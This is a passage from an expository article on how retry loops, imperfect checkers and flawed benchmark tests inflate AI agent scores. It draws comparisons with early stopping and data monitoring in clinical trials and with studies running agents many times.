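The finding that the best cap on attempts is often below ten therefore depends on the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. If there is no penalty, another attempt can never reduce the expected number of right answers, because the loop retries only when the checker has accepted nothing so far. The best cap also varied between models, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues could not identify. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, whose share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with the number of attempts.

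The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier and human-written tests that the authors assume never reject a correct program. The ceiling doesn't depend on either choice, because any false-acceptance rate above zero creates one.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested these ideas on published data from mathematics, science questions, programming and software agents. He proved the formula for right answers within K attempts in a slightly different setting, where a system draws all K answers and then submits one at random from those the checker accepted. This gives the same success rate as stopping at the first accepted answer, so any attempts after that are wasted. In simulations based on programming-contest data, stopping early matched the success rate of the full budget while using 5–25% less of it. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 points.

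Iyengar also measured b directly. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, b was strongly correlated with ability (rank correlation 0.97). He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 result, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which falls as models improve.

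Both can hold at once because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, with tests that accept every correct program. About 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would then be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. An evaluator still has to measure b separately for each model.

Iyengar found that a stricter threshold removes the effect for checkers that give a score, but pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. After he reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did so.

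In these data, language models are much weaker checkers than tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, eight judging models accepted on average 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the 30% agent, given up to five attempts per task, would have an answer accepted on about 99% of tasks, and the accepted answer would be right on about 44% of tasks.

Asking more judges did not help there, because a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Taking a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional increase than for right answers. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

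A checker can also lower an agent's success when the agent gets only one attempt. In runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, submitting a single patch without a check resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if a judging model rated it above 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. Iyengar's planning method used no checker when one attempt was allowed, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more. His formulas assume that attempts at a task are independent, so they may be inaccurate when an agent keeps producing nearly the same answer.

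### How often benchmark tests are wrong

Mistakes in a benchmark's tests affect the score even when each task gets one attempt. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined patches that agents had submitted to SWE-bench. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each issue and looked for cases where an agent's patch and the human developers' patch behaved differently. Two authors then reviewed the differences by hand.

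SWE-bench marked at least 345 wrong patches as passing, 176 in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. One task was to make a plotting library's curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test removed both coordinates at once, so a patch passed even though it crashed when only one was missing.

Some of the 345 wrong patches passed for a different reason. The evaluation software misread the test logs, sometimes mistaking a comment for a test name. Fixing this alone exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

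The weak tests were concentrated in a few issues, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified. Of the patches that passed on those issues, 28.4% in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. Overall scores changed less. The leading agent on Verified dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the runner-up. But the agents' scores were so close that the corrections changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified.

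Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of one agent's 251 patches, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed, and a study of three other systems, which found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong on average. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%.

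That last figure is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, but we can also use it to estimate b roughly. Thirty agents each attempted 500 issues, giving 15,000 results, of which 3,959 were failures. If the strengthened tests are correct and every failure was a wrong patch, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or about 36%.

Some of the failed patches were probably correct. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that enforce details not stated in the task. Their judging models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed then passed. Counting those patches as successes would raise the top 30 scores by up to 12 points, although the loosened tests may also accept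 some wrong patches.

On a single attempt, false rejections can offset false acceptances, and a score may be too low. Retries reduce this offset because an agent whose correct patch fails an overly specific test gets another attempt, which may happen to match the unstated detail. The loop ends once a patch passes, so a wrong patch that passes still counts as a success.

Retrying can succeed by chance when tests are unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch. Some patches depended on the order of items in an unordered collection and passed only on some runs, so enough retries would get one accepted. Their overall results were similar after they removed these issues.

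### Tests that the agent writes itself

A coding agent usually cannot see the tests that will judge its patch, so it writes its own. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones on 619 tasks. Earlier benchmarks checked only whether a test fails on the buggy program and passes on the developers' fix. A test that does both can still reject correct patches that work differently from the developers' fix, or accept patches that fix only part of the bug.

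The benefit of retrying can depend heavily on the tests that decide when to stop. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes a short reflection on each failure and reads it before trying again. For programming problems, the agent wrote up to six tests and stopped retrying when a program passed them all. The success rate on HumanEval rose from 80.1% with a single GPT-4 attempt to 91.0%, but on MBPP it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

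Shinn and colleagues attribute the MBPP result to these false acceptances, but false acceptances can't fully explain it. If the loop accepts a wrong first program, the result is the same as with a single attempt. Apart from chance, the score can fall below the single-attempt rate only if the loop rejects a correct program and ends with a wrong one. The loop had many opportunities to do this, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests were correct.

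### Loops stopped by the answer key

Shinn and colleagues used a different stopping rule for 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the software compared the agent's answer with the benchmark's. If the two matched, the loop ended. Otherwise, the agent reflected and tried again until it had failed three times in a row. The accuracy of one version of the agent, using GPT-4, rose from 39% to 51%.

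Retrying alone does not explain that gain, because agents that retried without writing reflections solved none of the questions they had failed at first. The reflections seem to have helped, but agents wrote them only after the answer key showed that their answers were wrong.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared self-correction with and without the answer key. A model answered a question, criticised its own answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the software stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

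| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopped by the key | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

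When the software uses the answer key to decide what to retry, the score cannot fall, because the software keeps every right answer and retries only the wrong ones. Raising the score this way can take little skill. Each common-sense question has five options, so GPT-3.5 could have guessed at random among those the key had not yet ruled out. Two such guesses per missed question would, on average, correct half of them and raise the score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the reported 89.7%.

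Without the answer key, all six scores fell. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

These models were from 2023, but later work supports the same conclusion. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), reviewing research on self-correction, identifies finding errors, rather than fixing them, as the main bottleneck. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on five mathematics benchmarks. Once these models reached a candidate answer, further reflection rarely changed it.

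A deployed agent has no answer key because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a user who already had the answer would have little reason to ask the model. If an evaluation lets an agent retry until its answer matches the key, the resulting score is a form of pass@k.

### Checkers that almost never accept a wrong answer

Some tasks have a nearly perfect checker even though nobody knows the answer in advance. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers with no false acceptances, so the ceiling they describe does not apply. A false rejection, or a check that runs out of time, leads only to another attempt.

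Brown and colleagues found that drawing more answers helped much less when no checker could pick out the correct one. For formal proofs in Lean, the checker could identify a valid proof, so every additional problem for which the model produced one counted as a success. For ordinary mathematics problems, drawing 10,000 answers instead of 100 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or with a scoring model, the success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

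A short retry loop can be safe even with an imperfect checker. Iyengar proves that false acceptances can lower the success rate within K attempts by at most K times the average b, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the success rate within five attempts falls by at most half a percentage point. In the example at the start of this section, lowering b from 10% to 1% reduces the overstatement after five attempts from 17.5 percentage points to 2.

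Long retry loops need a much more accurate checker, because most of their late successes come from tasks the agent rarely solves. If an agent solves a task once in a thousand attempts and the checker accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. The checker's false-acceptance rate therefore has to be well below the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks the loop is meant to solve.

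Even a proof checker checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. If that statement does not capture the intended question, the retry loop can end with a valid proof that does not answer the question.

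## What clinical trials show about stopping early

Medical statisticians worked on stopping rules long before anyone tested an AI agent. Clinical trial results arrive patient by patient over months or years, and researchers have good reasons to check them before the trial ends. A treatment that saves lives should also go to patients in the comparison group, and a harmful one should be stopped. But each time researchers check, they have another chance to mistake a lucky run of results for a real effect.

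### Looking again and again

A standard significance test computes z, the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference typically varies by chance. If the treatment does nothing, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers by convention call such a result significant. This 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size the researchers fixed in advance.

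Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described how an "unscrupulous experimenter" could defeat the test by collecting data until z passes the threshold and then stopping. The law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that z will eventually pass any fixed threshold, because the largest swings of a random sum, measured in standard errors, grow roughly as √(2 log log n) with the sample size n. This quantity passes 1.96 at about 900 observations, but it passes 3.09, the stricter threshold in Robbins's example, only at about 10^51, although a lucky run can reach 3.09 much sooner. Nobody has to intend any deception, since the experimenter and the statistician, as Robbins remarks, "are often the same person".

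We can infer little about a trial with five or ten looks at the data from a result about unlimited looks. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) shows that the false-positive rate becomes noticeably high even without a very large number of tests. The middle column below gives the rate for a normally distributed outcome, with equal batches of data between looks and a threshold of 1.96 each time. The last column gives the rate if each look used only new data.

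| Looks | Each look uses all data so far | Each look uses only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |

The last column is the retry formula 1 − (1 − p)^K with p = 5%. Repeated looks at accumulating data produce fewer false positives than independent retries because the looks overlap. Nine tenths of the data in the tenth look were already in the ninth, so if the ninth result wasn't significant, the tenth probably won't be either.

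Robbins suggested two remedies. Researchers could fix the sample size before they start, which is often too rigid in practice, or they could set a minimum and a maximum size. For the second, he bounded the false-positive rate using the ratio of the maximum to the minimum. The risk of a false positive is therefore about the same whether researchers can stop anywhere between 100 and 200 patients or anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000.

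### Boundaries for five looks

Another remedy is to plan several looks at the data and make each test stricter. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an early version. McPherson calculated that ten looks at the 5% level raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time brings the rate back to 5%. He also insisted that the trial's protocol state the number and timing of the looks.

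Stuart Pocock developed this constant threshold into a general design in 1977. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold in 1979 that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. Their threshold at look k of K is C × √(K / k), where C is 2.040 for five looks. Both designs in this table have an overall false-positive rate of 5%. The percentages are the significance levels for each z.

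| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 (1.6%) | 4.562 (0.0005%) |
| 2 | 2.413 (1.6%) | 3.226 (0.13%) |
| 3 | 2.413 (1.6%) | 2.634 (0.84%) |
| 4 | 2.413 (1.6%) | 2.281 (2.3%) |
| 5 | 2.413 (1.6%) | 2.040 (4.1%) |

Suppose a trial has five batches, each with 100 treated patients and 100 controls. In the first batch, 63 treated patients and 45 controls recover, which gives z = 2.55. The result would be significant under an ordinary test, and a Pocock design would stop the trial. An O'Brien–Fleming design would continue, because stopping this early would require at least 77 recoveries among the treated patients, given 45 among the controls.

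Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early but requires stronger evidence at the final look. In a trial with five looks, a final result of z = 2.2 is significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. To have a 90% chance of detecting a given effect with five looks, investigators using Pocock's design must plan for about 21% more patients than in a trial with no interim looks. With O'Brien–Fleming, they need less than 3% more.

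### Spending the error a little at a time

Both designs assume that the researchers know how many looks there will be and that equal amounts of data separate them. Real committees meet on calendar dates, and recruitment runs fast or slow. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the fixed table with an *error-spending function*, α(t). Here t is the share of the planned data already collected, and α(t) is how much of the allowed false-positive rate the trial may have used by then. Two functions became standard:

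- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z* / √t)
- Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z* is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. Both functions start at 0 and reach the full α when all the data are in. A test for differences in both directions usually gives each direction 2.5% and doubles the result. With α = 2.5%, z* is 2.241.

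The O'Brien–Fleming type gives this schedule for five equally spaced looks:

| Data collected | Spent so far | Newly available | Boundary for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 4.877 |
| 40% | 0.079% | 0.079% | 3.357 |
| 60% | 0.762% | 0.683% | 2.680 |
| 80% | 2.442% | 1.680% | 2.290 |
| 100% | 5.000% | 2.558% | 2.031 |

At 40% of the data, for instance, √t is 0.632 and 2.241 / 0.632 is 3.544. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.544 with probability 0.0197%. The formula doubles this, and doubling again to cover both directions gives 0.079%. The statistician then finds the boundary that a useless treatment has a 0.079% chance of crossing at the second look without having crossed at the first. Because the two looks share data, this takes numerical integration, which gives a boundary of 3.357.

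If the committee cannot hold its second meeting until half of the data are in, the function has released 0.305% by then, and the boundary for that look becomes about 2.96. Later boundaries are calculated in the same way, and nobody needs to have foreseen the delay. The method does require researchers to keep the function they started with and not to schedule extra looks because the results seem promising. The Pocock type of function releases more at early looks. With five looks, it releases 1.48% at the first, and its boundaries fall only from 2.438 to 2.386. Confidence sequences even permit a look after every observation.

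A trial can also stop for futility, meaning that the treatment seems unlikely to work. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that futility rules be nonbinding, so that a committee may continue a disappointing trial without raising the false-positive rate. A binding rule allows a less strict boundary for success, but the calculated false-positive rate is then valid only if the researchers follow the rule and stop when results are poor.

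ICH endorsed E20 as a draft for public comment in June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still listed it as a draft in May 2026.

### Keeping the results from the people who run the trial

Stopping boundaries govern only the decision to stop. People who see interim results can influence a trial in many other ways, so large trials often have a *data monitoring committee* review those results. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), also a draft, describes how one should work. In July 2026, FDA's page for it still carried the notice "not final nor is it in effect", and the draft will replace the March 2006 guidance only when FDA finalises it. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research without informed consent, but FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

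The sponsor, usually the company developing the treatment, appoints the members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. Most are clinicians in the relevant specialty or people experienced in running trials, and one should be a biostatistician. If the trial's risks are unusually high, the members may also include an ethicist. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. FDA considers that people known to have strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable.

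The committee's meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators may discuss recruitment, dropouts and the quality of the data. In the closed session, the committee sees results for each treatment group, and the only other person present is the statistician who prepared them. Calling the groups A and B does not blind the results, since a reader could easily guess which is which. The committee then makes a recommendation, most often to continue as planned, and the sponsor decides whether to follow it.

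The committee follows a written charter, which all members should agree to before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter specifies when the committee will meet, which analyses it will see, the statistical criteria for stopping, who may attend each session and how the results will stay confidential. It should also say that the committee has no role in redesigning the trial after seeing unblinded data. The committee may carry out a change that the protocol already provides for, such as dropping one of two doses, but it shouldn't devise a new one after seeing the results.

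ICH says sponsors and investigators should not see interim results because knowing them can change how they run the trial. A doctor who hears that the early results are weak may enrol fewer patients or different ones, or assess their outcomes differently. Such changes are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". Even a new sample size can reveal the interim effect if it was based on that effect, because anyone who knows the rule can calculate one from the other. ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sample sizes, so that each is compatible with a wide range of results.

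A sponsor that has not seen its own interim results can also change its protocol without anyone suspecting that those results prompted the change. It may want to do this if, for example, another company publishes a trial of a similar drug.

The monitoring committee should not decide what counts as an outcome, because it has seen the results by group. A sponsor may set up a separate adjudication committee to check whether each reported event meets the protocol's definition, for example whether a patient with chest pain had a heart attack. FDA expects the adjudication committee's members not to know which treatment the patient received, even in a trial where the patient and the doctor both know. Knowing could bias their decisions, and no stopping boundary could correct that bias, because it would enter the data before any test begins.

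### How much early stopping exaggerates

A stopping boundary can hold the false-positive rate at exactly 5% and still leave the estimated effect too large. For example, suppose each trial of a drug is planned for 20 patients but stops after ten if at least eight have recovered.

| True recovery rate | Trials that stop early | Average result when stopped | Average result when completed | All patients pooled |
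|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 50% |
| 70% | 38.3% | 84.6% | 65.5% | 70% |

A trial that stops early always shows a rate of 80% or more, whatever the true rate. Completed trials show rates that are slightly too low, because the trials with the luckiest starts stopped early. The two errors cancel when all the patients from a large number of such trials are pooled. This follows from Wald's identity, which also explains why the pooled log of a retry loop showed 50% when every task had the same difficulty.

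*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured the exaggeration in real trials by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had addressed the same 63 medical questions without stopping early. Specialists who had not seen the trials' results judged whether the questions matched. For each question, the team divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others. Relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with treatment divided by the rate without it.

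On average, the relative risk in trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in trials that were not stopped early (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the relative risk was 0.80 in the trials not stopped early, a 20% reduction, it would typically be about 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

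The exaggeration depended heavily on how many outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, a stopped trial had recorded:

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

Formal stopping rules did not clearly reduce exaggeration of treatment effects. Of the 91 trials stopped early, 69 had a rule, and the most common named type was O'Brien–Fleming (22 trials). The exaggeration was smaller on average in trials with a rule, but the difference was no longer significant after Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events. This makes sense because a strict early boundary limits exaggeration largely by delaying stopping until more data are available.

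An earlier review by the same group, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005), similarly found implausibly large effects, particularly in trials with few events. Many of the trial reports also left out important information about the decision to stop.

### The argument over pooling

The medical journal JAMA printed four critical letters about the 2010 study under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected to comparing stopped trials with completed ones, because which group a trial belongs to depends on its results. They likened this to assigning patients to "treated" or "control" after seeing who had done well. The small example above supports this objection. In its first row, the stopped and completed trials differ by 33 percentage points, although they test the same drug under the same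 rule.

Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure and that the concept makes no sense for a subset of trials chosen by their results. They consider the average effect across all trials, stopped and completed, close to correct. Combining every trial on a question therefore leaves no important bias to fix, but leaving out the stopped trials creates a bias in the other direction.

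Later theory mostly supports the advice to include stopped trials when pooling results. *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* (Schou and Marschner, 2011) used theory and simulation to study the effect of excluding them. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility* (2020), it found a bias of about 10–20% of the true effect in trials that have one interim analysis at the halfway point and go on to finish, while combining all trials gives an "essentially unbiased" estimate. But *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2023) lists several authors who still think that ignoring the stopping rules can bias a combined estimate.

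In reply to the letters, Bassler's team compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and got a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.71. This rebuts the charge that the whole gap came from comparing winners with losers. It does not rebut Goodman, Berry and Wittes, who were defending the combined estimate, not the stopped trials. One would expect a ratio of 0.85 if stopped trials overestimate the effect and the combined estimate is about right.

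The team's stronger reply is that pooling works only if the unlucky trials are included, and many are not. Bassler and colleagues cite evidence that trials with positive findings have nearly four times the odds of publication. They also suggest a "freezing effect", in which a published success discourages later trials that would have brought the average down. The pooled result might then exaggerate the benefit even if every trial followed its stopping rule.

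Pooling also assumes that the trials measure the same effect. If half of the small trials above test a drug that works for 50% of patients and half test one that works for 70%, pooling all the patients gives 59.1% instead of the two drugs' average of 60%. This happens because the better drug's trials stop sooner and contribute fewer patients. The error is small because most trials still run to the end. It was much larger in the retry logs, where easy tasks stopped after one attempt and impossible ones used all three.

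The ratio of 0.71 may be partly due to comparing trials that addressed different questions. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney noticed that the study compared a stopped trial of the drug trastuzumab in early breast cancer with three others, two of which treated cancer that had already spread. The third, also in early cancer, found about as large a benefit as the stopped trial. But poor matching does not seem to be the main cause overall, since the ratio was 0.64 for the most closely matched questions and 0.69 for the least closely matched.

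Stopping early can still be justified. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney describe a trial of radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus that stopped recruiting after 90 patients. Three years later, 30% of those who received radiotherapy as well as chemotherapy were alive, while none of those who received only chemotherapy had survived. A more precise estimate would hardly have justified withholding the treatment. Bassler's team, however, consider early stopping ethically problematic when a trial has fewer than about 500 events and doctors need an accurate estimate, for instance to weigh a new drug's harms against its benefits.

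Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, two of whom had devised the boundaries described above, agreed that trials stopped early tend to overestimate the effect. They called the bias modest and pointed out that statisticians too rarely use the existing methods to correct for it. In its draft of E20, ICH asks for a main estimate with little or no bias and recommends adjusted estimates and confidence intervals for trials that may stop early.

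### Where the comparison with agents holds

An agent evaluation most resembles a clinical trial when the evaluator compares two agents, adds runs in batches, tests the difference after each batch and stops when it becomes significant. If the evaluator tests five times at the 5% level, two equally good agents will appear to differ about 14% of the time. The stopping boundaries used in clinical trials correct this inflation.

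A retry loop on a single task differs from a trial with repeated looks, because the trial keeps all its data. If the first 200 patients do badly, they still count at the second look and pull the result down. If a loop fails four times and then succeeds, it usually records a solved task, and the four failures don't affect the score. The loop is more like a researcher who runs a fresh trial each time and publishes the first significant one. The last column of the table of repeated looks covers this case. Ten fresh trials produce a false positive 40% of the time, compared with 19% for ten looks at one trial.

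The difference also affects how strict a correction must be. If an agent cannot solve a task and its checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the checker will accept at least one wrong answer in five independent attempts 22.6% of the time. To keep that figure at 5%, the checker may accept only about 1.0% of wrong answers, which is stricter than Pocock's 1.6% because separate attempts do not overlap. Few retry loops make this kind of correction. Iyengar's method, which raises the checker's threshold when more attempts are available, comes closest.

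Few clinical trials stop early for success, but a retry loop, which can stop early only for success, ends most of a capable agent's tasks that way. A score based on solved tasks therefore has no large group of completed, slightly unlucky results to offset the lucky ones. Averaging over 500 tasks makes the score more precise but leaves it just as far above the single-attempt rate.

The comparison with stopping a trial early does not apply if an evaluation is meant to measure success within several attempts, because a correct answer on the third try is then not a false positive. Similarly, a trial could define its outcome as recovery within three courses of antibiotics and count a patient who recovers after the third course as a success, without any statistical correction.

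The separation of roles in clinical trials applies to agent evaluations better than the trials' formulas do. A company that tests its own agent acts as sponsor, monitoring committee and adjudicator. Its engineers can see the scores and know whose agent crashed when they decide which crashed attempts to rerun. Even if software reruns attempts automatically, the engineer who sets its retry policy may have a stake in the outcome, especially if the first scores are already available.

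## Experiments that run the same agent many times

How much retries raise a score depends on how an agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and one run per task cannot measure that. In 2026 several research groups ran the same agents on the same tasks repeatedly, in one case up to 32 times.

### Ten runs of one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The configurations were every combination of three open-weight models, two kinds of agent software and two temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word.

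The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, came from the model Devstral-2 at temperature 0.

Runs of the same agent can differ even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests slightly change the calculations, and a single different token can change what the agent does next. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the issue.

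For all six pairings of model and software, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. Unlike Gumaan's much smaller models, these agents did not tend to repeat themselves after a clean restart, so retrying them can help even at temperature 0. Temperature 0 can also lower scores. With the same software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

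With the other software, DeepSWE-preview's single-attempt success rate was 34.4%. The ten runs also give its success rates over five attempts, which are far from what equally difficult issues would produce:

| | Measured | If every issue had a 34.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| At least one of five (pass@5) | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| All five (pass^5) | 15.5% | 0.5% |

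Five attempts add 18.5 points, about a third of what the uniform calculation predicts. Over five attempts, the agent fails every time on 47% of the issues, succeeds every time on 15.5%, and gets mixed results on the remaining 37%. Retries can raise the score only on the issues with mixed results. Devstral-2, a stronger agent, gets mixed results on fewer issues. It solved 63.5% of the issues on one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% on all five.

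An agent's total score can stay fairly steady between runs even when many individual results change. DeepSWE-preview's total had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If attempts are independent, this implies that two runs get different results on roughly 110 of the 500 issues, but their totals differ by fewer than ten issues on average because most of the changes cancel out. This is why the best of its ten full runs scored only 2.6 points above the average, while taking the best of five attempts at each issue adds 18.5 points.

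The largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 at temperature 0 with the software on which it scored lower. Its score rose from 35.4% to about 60%, close to the 63.8% it reached in a single attempt with the other software. If one developer reported the first system's pass@5 and another reported the second system's pass@1, both as "success rate", the two agents would look nearly equal.

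Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many full runs of each agent, n, a fair comparison needs:

- n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their data, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The formula assumes that the experimenter chooses n in advance.

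Other benchmarks show the same kind of variation. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares the best of four runs with the average of the four for 76 configurations. The best was higher than the average in all 76, so every configuration's results varied between runs. For one agent on 45 tasks from SWE-bench, the gap was 19.4 points.

### Do newer models agree with themselves more?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where its developer allowed that setting.

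Their measure of whether repeated attempts have the same outcome is, for each task,

- outcome consistency = 1 − s² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded and s² is the sample variance of the five results. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The agent's score is the average over tasks.

This formula depends only on the share of tasks on which all five attempts agree. If they agree, s² is zero and the task scores 1. If they disagree, s² is always 1.25 times p̂(1 − p̂), whether the split is four to one or three to two. The share of tasks with five identical results is 100% minus the gap between pass@5 and pass^5, so the measure gives the same information as that gap. For instance, DeepSWE-preview's gap of 37.4 points means that all five attempts agree on 62.6% of issues.

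Five failures count as much toward consistency as five successes, so an agent that never solves anything is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues divide by p̂(1 − p̂) to separate consistency from ability, but the division cannot do that for such an agent. They also observe that small models are often as consistent as large ones or more so, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Because repeated failure counts as consistency, the reason may also be that small models fail more tasks every time.

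The headline result concerns a broader reliability score, which averages three components:

- consistency, which covers outcomes, the sequence of actions and the use of resources
- robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results

Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on τ-bench and GAIA. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. A later Princeton University summary, covering 24 months of models, describes the same pattern.

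The broader score could rise only a little because most models already handled tool faults and format changes almost perfectly. This limit cannot explain the results for outcome consistency, since consistency remained low across all the models.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement unless a model never fails, in response to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They say two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly, since one may fail on a fixed set of tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails.

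### Twenty attempts at office work

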